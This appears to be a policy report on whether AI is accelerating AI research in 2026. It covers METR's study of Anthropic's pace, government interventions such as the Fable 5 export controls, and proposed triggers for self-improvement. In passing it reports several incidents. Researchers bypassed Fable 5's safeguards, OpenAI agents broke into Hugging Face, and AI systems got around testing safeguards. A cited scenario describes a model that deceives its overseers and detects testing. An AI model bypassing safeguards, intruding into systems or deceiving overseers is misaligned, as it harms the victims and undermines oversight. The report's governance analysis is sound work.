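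When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and checkable results. They said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The index alone could not support even that much confidence, and the team relied heavily on other evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

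### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that the most obvious alternative cause, faster growth in training compute, did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

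AI was still mostly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The 80% matters because the second condition can be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, AI alone has to double the pace. A factor of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.72 times the old one. On a looser reading, the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. Cotra read the policy this way and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already. She works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence.

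The baseline is also open to argument. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained past rate, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company's fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, a factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6 (1.9/1.2). Cotra's reading therefore seems reasonable but not certain, and a company could have denied crossing the threshold without misstating any number.

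Cotra also argued that a doubled pace is a much larger change than it sounds. AI capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, better methods must supply all of the extra growth. Their contribution must triple if they used to supply half of the growth, or grow by a factor of 2.5 if they used to supply two-thirds.

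Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast.

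In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa is right that feeling faster at one's desk is different from producing better models faster, but in Cotra's model a twelvefold gain for researchers would roughly correspond to a twofold gain in capabilities. This agreement only weakly supports her figure, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

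Other estimates of the researchers' speed-up were lower. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–24, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to infer that coding agents alone had still made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If people spend half their time on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

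In Cotra's model, methods and compute each supplied half of the earlier growth, and researchers who work twice as fast raise the overall pace by a factor of only about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's finding than by how many people it surprised.

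A controlled experiment would be better evidence than polls or counts of code, but METR has found such experiments increasingly hard to run. Its experiment in the first half of 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, begun that August, in which more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gained most were therefore missing from the sample, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long they spent on each task. Finding programmers who will work without AI for comparison gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

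### A jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's scores could have risen unusually far because of one very good model, after which progress returned to its old pace. The dispute began in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. One plausible explanation was that Mythos was larger than Anthropic's previous models. The company then reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. If AI had permanently sped up Anthropic's research, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to stand out too, but Opus models seem to be smaller than Mythos, which could also explain why it didn't.

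Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue for a one-time jump from the public models alone, but not after seeing the unreleased models' scores. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. The best evidence for distinguishing between the two explanations was therefore inside the company, and outsiders could not have obtained it by watching releases more carefully.

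AI progress had also sped up before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. In April, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A method like this can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research, so it might meet Anthropic's first condition but not the second.

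Industry-wide figures can mislead in both directions. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company's growth rate had changed. An industry average can also hide a sharp acceleration in one company's capabilities.

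Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of its progress. In October, according to Decrypt, the company said it had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, its executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

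Both statements may be correct. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing much of the work needed just to keep the index rising at its old rate. Or the situation may have changed within a few weeks. Outsiders cannot tell, because Google DeepMind has published no independent study like METR's. The October figures are still some evidence that not every leading company has doubled its pace.

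### Why the measurement comes late

Even a company that measures honestly and often will notice a change of pace only after some delay. Suppose a capability index stands at 100 and has been rising by 1 point a month, and the pace then doubles to 2. Each score has a standard error, or typical random error, of 2 points. Analysts know the old trend exactly and will announce a change only when the latest score is more than 4 points, or two standard errors, above that trend.

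| Months since the change | Old trend | Actual index | Gap in points | Progress since the change, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 102 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 102 | 104 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 104 | 108 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 108 | 116 | 8 | 16 |

The gap exceeds 4 points only after four months. By then the company has made progress that would have taken eight months at the old pace, and nobody had planned for half of it.

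The analysts could announce a change at one standard error and save two months, but they would raise many more false alarms. If the pace had not changed at all and the errors were independent, a year of monthly readings would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm at one standard error, compared with about 24% at two. More accurate tests that halved the standard error would cut the delay from four months to two without adding any false alarms, but saturation is making the existing tests less accurate.

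At month four, the analysts still could not rule out a one-time jump, because a single model 4 points better than expected would have produced the same reading. After such a jump the gap would stay at 4 points, while under a lasting change it would reach 8 points by month eight. The two explanations would therefore take another four months to differ by two standard errors. By then, if the change was lasting, the company would have made progress that would have taken sixteen months at the old pace.

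Real analysts do somewhat better because they fit a line to many scores instead of relying on the latest one, but somewhat worse because they do not know the old trend exactly. Even with a year of data from after October 2025, including scores for unreleased models, METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

A careful study takes further time. METR also measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On 20 November it reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Eleven weeks are about two and a half months, so time horizons would grow by a factor of

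2^(2.5/3.6) ≈ 1.6

between the first and last days of a study as long as METR's. At the older estimate of one doubling every seven months, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.3. A fixed period of study therefore covers more change as progress speeds up, and the conclusions describe a less capable generation of models than the one in use when people read them.

Late detection has already happened with this measure. When METR introduced time horizons in 2025, it estimated that they doubled every seven months but noted that the doubling time since 2024 might have been three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster trend, so it was speculative. *METR Time Horizons* describes how a later update, with more models, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. By then, the faster trend had lasted more than a year.

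That figure also complicates the argument about Anthropic. If time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months by early 2026 and every 3.6 months in November, they had been growing quickly for some time but had not sped up further. Anthropic's index shows a change of pace after October 2025. The measures use different tasks and cover different companies, so neither refutes the other, but someone looking only at time horizons would have had little reason to announce a new acceleration in 2026.

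### A crossing that the company expected

Because Anthropic's policy uses the word "expect", the company can declare that it has met the threshold when it forecasts a doubled pace, without waiting for measurements to prove one. It did so on 10 November. In an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

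METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already met the threshold. If so, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so, about as long as the delay in the hypothetical example. The provision for forecasts may have shortened the delay, but it did not give advance warning.

A threshold that depends on expectations is also easier to dispute than one that depends on measurements, because outsiders cannot check what a company expects. Anthropic had reasons both to claim and to deny that it had crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Investors might welcome news that its research had doubled in speed, but crossing a safety threshold could invite regulation. On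 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, so an announcement that his own company had sped up was awkward.

People looking for an alarm could easily have missed the announcement. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the early November version of the filing for a trade publication. Its headline was about the quarter's loss, and the summary below put the new text on AI safety last, after revenue and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

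METR's study was easier to notice, but Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could list the subjects of the missing evidence, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. It said readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the central finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

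The study's independence had limits too. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, but it criticised them anyway, which is a reason to give its judgement some weight.

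Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument serves the company's interests, but it may be right. If the evidence for an acceleration reveals how to achieve one, publishing it could make the danger worse, just as sharing the decoded Japanese messages more widely in 1941 risked losing the source. Officials could avoid the risks of publication by reading the evidence in private, if they had the power to demand it and staff who could interpret it.

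## What governments acted on in 2026

American officials saw some of the companies' evidence in private in 2026, and they repeatedly tried to hold back a model or a line of research, each time because they were worried about hacking or codebreaking. Over the same months, scientists, company heads and other governments warned that AI was advancing too fast to control, but their warnings led mostly to more statements.

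Governments may act on concrete security harms but only talk about faster AI progress. If so, no government would treat a takeoff as an emergency until it looked like a security problem.

### Vetting models for hacking ability

In April, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious flaws in software. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the staff of a congressional committee on such models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) calls this one of the companies' first briefings to lawmakers about the threat.

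In May, President Trump postponed a ceremony for an order on vetting AI models because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order required officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing. PPC Land noted that it closely resembled the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, except that Biden's was compulsory.

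The order came about two months after Mythos Preview, before any disaster, in response to what such a model could do. But its tests cover only hacking, so a model that doubled the speed of AI research without being better at hacking would not qualify for vetting.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Fable 5, after officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to do so. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but did not describe it.

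A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

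Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter, and accounts of what prompted it differ. The best-supported account begins with Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested billions of dollars in the company. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write for Reuters that, according to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards and had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write demonstration code. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* describes similar warnings from other technology executives.

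Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which draws on The Economist, gives a rival account. It traces the alarm to the government's own tests, in which Mythos penetrated systems at the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials also reportedly suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Fortune (2026) found no explanation of the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

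Government specialists had been testing Mythos since April, so the tests alone cannot explain a 90-minute ultimatum in June. The most likely trigger is Amazon's report. The tests had probably already frightened officials, which could explain why they took the report so seriously, and why the order covered Mythos 5 even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5.

The report may have described very little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model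 Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives also asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that there was no "real risk to justify it". They had an interest too, because their companies wanted to use the models to find flaws in their own systems.

Politics may have played a part. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on certain military uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. That cannot fully explain the government's actions, because within two weeks the White House was also trying to hold back a model from OpenAI.

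### An old power stretched to fit

Lutnick relied on export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

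Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about computer chips bound for China, but it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

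The law fit the problem poorly, but it let officials act within an afternoon. It also made their first step very large, since hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. WHO's emergency committee faced a similar all-or-nothing choice in January 2020 and split evenly. In June 2026 the officials took the drastic option first. Lutnick then exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, DW reported.

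In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's approach as volatile and argued that it undercut safety efforts elsewhere.

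The 18 days of controls are strong evidence that governments don't always wait for near-certainty before acting. Officials imposed a heavy burden on a leading company because of a single disputed report. They may have been wrong about the danger, but they evidently didn't need a disaster, or even agreement among experts, before using the strongest power available to them.

Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent procedure set out in statute.

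### Requests without an order

After OpenAI showed officials what its next model, GPT-5.6, could do, two White House offices asked the company to release it at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed on 26 June and called the limit a short-term step. It released the model publicly in July (Defense One, 2026).

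In this case officials cited security concerns and OpenAI complied, although there was no reported bypass, incident or legal order. It is unclear how voluntary this was, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had refused a similar request and received Lutnick's letter within hours.

The request about cryptography took longer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately warning the NSA and the federal centre for AI standards since the summer that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

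The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency also wanted the companies to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate with it.

It is unclear how much came of this. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They also wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three days later the NSA was pushing back on reports that it had asked for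 a pause. Nobody disputes that the agency publicly urged organisations to replace their encryption, which it did sooner than the companies had expected.

| Episode | Evidence officials had | Decision | Delay | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting order, 2 June | Hacking ability of Mythos Preview, known since April | Voluntary access before release | About two months | Executive order |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A reported bypass, after months of government tests | Licence needed for every foreign user | About four hours after the telephoned ultimatum | Export-control law |
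| GPT-5.6, late June | OpenAI's preview of the model | Approved partners first | None, since officials acted before release | None, a request |
| Cryptography, autumn | Private warnings from companies since the summer | Reported request to pause research | Up to several months | None known, a request |

In the cryptography case, the government could evaluate the claims itself. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to both probe the strongest models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Its mathematicians were in much the same position as the interpreters who recognised the missile sites in 1962. No agency has comparable experience measuring whether AI research is speeding up.

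VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Any count of what governments acted on is therefore incomplete. Officials could have responded to acceleration in secret, though the known examples all concern security.

### Warnings about the pace of progress

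In June Anthropic called for preparations for a coordinated slowdown. In July employees of the leading companies asked for much the same in their open letter. Fortune (2026) describes the letter as a request for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Neither these appeals nor Amodei's on 12 September led the US government to limit the pace of development.

Other governments responded more warmly, but they had less power over the companies. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a two-page paper, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. They wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. *The Group Chat Where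 World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the alliance formed over text messages. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked Canada's Mark Carney to join, Carney agreed within ten minutes.

The Call did not create the tests or the body, and it is only partly a warning about acceleration. The leaders who signed it wanted to control the technology as a whole. They mention rapid development, but the recent events they cite are security incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

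Two days later the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation. Amodei told the UN that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). AI pioneers issued a separate statement that month. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but also wrote that the situation required practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

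On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He then signed a voluntary accord with Amodei and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, and called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the accord's main terms. Each company would set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to.

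The accord still counts as a response to public pressure. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that it came amid mounting calls for tighter guardrails. An outside auditor could find problems that a company would prefer to overlook, but a company could pass every audit while doubling its pace of development.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. VandeHei thinks the NSA's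 hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. If so, the warnings about security affected who leads the body Trump created to promote AI.

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China and the United States made their one joint decision, which was to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could carry a warning about a runaway system, but the agreement doesn't cover the speed of development. Trump told reporters afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, because the United States was leading.

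In November an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to discuss but does not bind the government to a policy.

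Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited his government's AI Security Institute in a speech on 30 November. Unlike Trump's critics in Congress, he could call on government specialists who had their own test results. By early December, the speech had not had time to change much. In the same week as the speech, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the US Senate and urged a pause. American law leaves the decision to declare a national emergency to the president, who had just promised not to restrain the technology.

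### Whether security harms explain the difference

At first sight, the events of 2026 fit the hypothesis. In November, Anthropic gave both kinds of warning within weeks of each other, which allows an unusually close comparison. No government publicly restricted anything after Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, but its private warnings about encryption reportedly led to a request to stop.

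The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had designed its threshold as an early warning, and the evidence for it was heavily redacted. Officials also learned from the encryption warning what might fail and what they could ask for, whereas an official who accepts that research is going twice as fast still has to work out what to do about it.

Another difference is that a slowdown would affect every American developer, whereas withdrawing Fable 5 hurt mainly one company and its customers. Trump regards AI as a winner-take-all race with China. Security restrictions can help the US win it by keeping powerful tools away from rivals, but he sees a slowdown as giving up the lead.

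The intrusion at Hugging Face in July is the main evidence against the hypothesis. It was a security harm with a victim and a culprit, but it led only to letters, subpoenas and questions, not a federal restriction. The vetting order and the request about GPT-5.6 did not follow any harm, so harm does not seem to be what prompted officials to act. In each case where they acted, they could imagine a foreign government or criminal using a particular ability against the United States. No foreign government or criminal was behind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the attack was over by the time anyone identified them.

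This narrower explanation fits all five cases, but five cases are easy to explain after the fact, and these all come from one country under one administration. Other explanations fit nearly as well. For example, officials may have responded to who was speaking, since Jassy could telephone the White House. But Amodei also had access, having signed the accord beside Trump, and he did not get a slowdown.

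The NSA's concern about cryptography was also a concern about AI progress, because the agency was alarmed by how fast AI was improving at mathematics. A takeoff might reach governments in the same way, as a series of dangerous abilities, each handled by a different agency with its own remedy. The NSA would deal with threats to encryption, and health officials with dangerous biology. As in other creeping crises, every agency might respond competently without anyone deciding what to do about the AI progress behind these abilities.

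### Statements as early steps towards law

It may be unfair to expect decisions so soon, since a treaty takes years to conclude, unlike an export-control letter, which takes an afternoon. Zeff and colleagues compare the leaders' campaign to the nuclear arms treaties of the first decades of the atomic age, and Carney has already proposed a global "technology stability" body to set norms and constraints. Even the signatories of Trump's accord wrote that it might make sense, over time, to turn its steps into law.

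Recent American history gives some support to this view. In 2023, seven months passed between the open letter calling for a pause and President Biden's order on safety tests. If the Call of September 2026 took as long to produce a binding rule, the rule would arrive in April 2027. In those seven months, the tasks that AI systems can complete would become almost four times as long (2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8) at the pace METR measured in November, a doubling every 3.6 months.

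Earlier appeals have a discouraging record. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* described at the time how hard it would be to turn the appeal into action. A year later the leaders of 21 countries were still only suggesting an oversight body.

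Biden's order suggests that statements can also matter by providing a policy for governments to adopt later. For over a year after its revocation, the order seemed to have had no lasting effect. But when Mythos alarmed Trump's officials in the spring of 2026, they adopted a voluntary version of a similar scheme within about two months. In Kingdon's terms, the policy had survived while the politics were against it, and was available when a window opened. A testing regime that Støre and Carney draft now could likewise be useful after the next scare, if there is enough time to set it up.

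## Triggers fixed in advance: proposals and laws

Governments can agree in advance on how they will respond to a scare and what evidence should trigger that response. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have safeguard Y in place if its model has capability X. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), his main argument was that people can prepare this way without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent.

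### The parts of a trigger

Such a commitment has to specify what to measure, who measures it, what level counts, whom they must tell and how fast, and what happens by default if nobody decides. Leaving out one part can make the others ineffective. In June 2026, a tool at OpenAI alerted staff about the company's agents, but no automatic response followed, so the test continued. WHO's January 2020 declaration reached every government but required almost nothing of them. The Sahm rule for recessions has a public measure and an exact level, but Congress never tied the proposed automatic payments to it.

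The default matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because it determines who has the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against model theft and misuse by users. The company had not shown that the model had reached the capability threshold for those protections, but it applied them because it could not clearly rule this out, as Zhang and colleagues note.

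The same choice would make a large difference to a threshold for the pace of progress. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration factor at 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The lower end is about 79% of the estimate and the upper end about 147%. Suppose later estimates are just as imprecise and the threshold is 2. If the company must act once analysts can no longer rule out a factor of 2, the rule takes effect at an estimate of about 1.4 (2/1.47). If it may wait until they have ruled out any factor below 2, the rule takes effect at about 2.5 (2/0.79). The choice between these standards of proof would therefore affect when the company must act more than raising the threshold from 2 to 2.2 would.

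### Emergency plans in China and the United States

China already has an emergency system that could hold such triggers. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In a paper first released in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues want to use capability thresholds in the first two phases. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

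Before a company offers a generative AI model to the Chinese public, it has to submit documents on its training data and its plans for monitoring, and the model has to pass tests for 31 risks. Zhang and colleagues propose adding to the documents a "frontier safety policy" that names several dangerous capability levels the current model has not reached and the safeguards the company will adopt at each. They also propose adding tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

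This proposal has a real default, since a regulator can refuse to register a model. But registration comes just before public release, and a company can use a model to speed up its own research for months before that. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, describes this problem. Zhang and colleagues also want companies to test models at set intervals during development, which would help if regulators could see the results. In one survey they cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results of risk evaluations.

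Chinese regulators can move quickly when they recognise a problem. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, and central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They cited data security, so the restrictions fit the American pattern of acting on a concrete security worry.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an American proposal from two years earlier, deals directly with a takeoff. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant has already made its research two to three times as fast. The next model makes it ten times as fast. Tests suggest that this model will soon be able to deceive its overseers, and it can tell when they are testing it. A few employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact, and outsiders see nothing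 unusual. National security officials have heard of intelligence explosions but worry more about China and AI-enabled weapons.

Most of the paper's recommendations would help officials detect such a situation. A government agency would regularly interview employees at AI companies, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place resident inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. Formal response plans could name the "red-lines" or "triggers" that activate them, and officials would rehearse the plans.

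Parts of this now exist. California protects whistleblowers at AI companies and has a channel for developers to report severe incidents to the state. China and the United States have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. METR interviewed Anthropic employees in 2026, but at the company's invitation and subject to its redactions. No AI company is publicly known to have a resident government inspector.

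In the 2024 scenario, research was already running at two to three times the old pace before the emergency, which began after the arrival of a model that made research ten times faster. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is early by that standard, even allowing for the difference between faster research and faster growth in capabilities. An early threshold is useful because the scenario leaves very little time between the tenfold speed-up and the loss of control.

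### Where to draw a line for self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, bases its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* on the view that AI self-improvement will probably build up through many compounding gains in models and the tools around them, rather than arrive in a single breakthrough. The institute finds broad agreement that this is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It began work on the question with a grant of $875,000, much less than one AI company spends on computing in a day.

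A trigger could be defined by how a company organises its research rather than how fast that research progresses. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An inspector could establish in a single visit what an AI is allowed to change and who approves the changes, whereas showing that progress has doubled in speed takes months of data and an agreed baseline.

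Huxiu's Chinese essay *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself", 2026) develops a five-level scheme of this kind.

| Level | What the AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises towards a goal that people have fixed | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limit its resources and submit to outside tests |
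| 4 | Does most of the research process | Obtain a special licence and accept continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself through the complete loop | Never do so unsupervised; experiment only under the tightest security and joint international evaluation |

Four "gates" accompany the levels. They restrict what the AI may modify, which resources it may use, and who evaluates its work, and they require human approval for every major change. The gate on evaluation would stop a single system from proposing, making and judging the same improvement.

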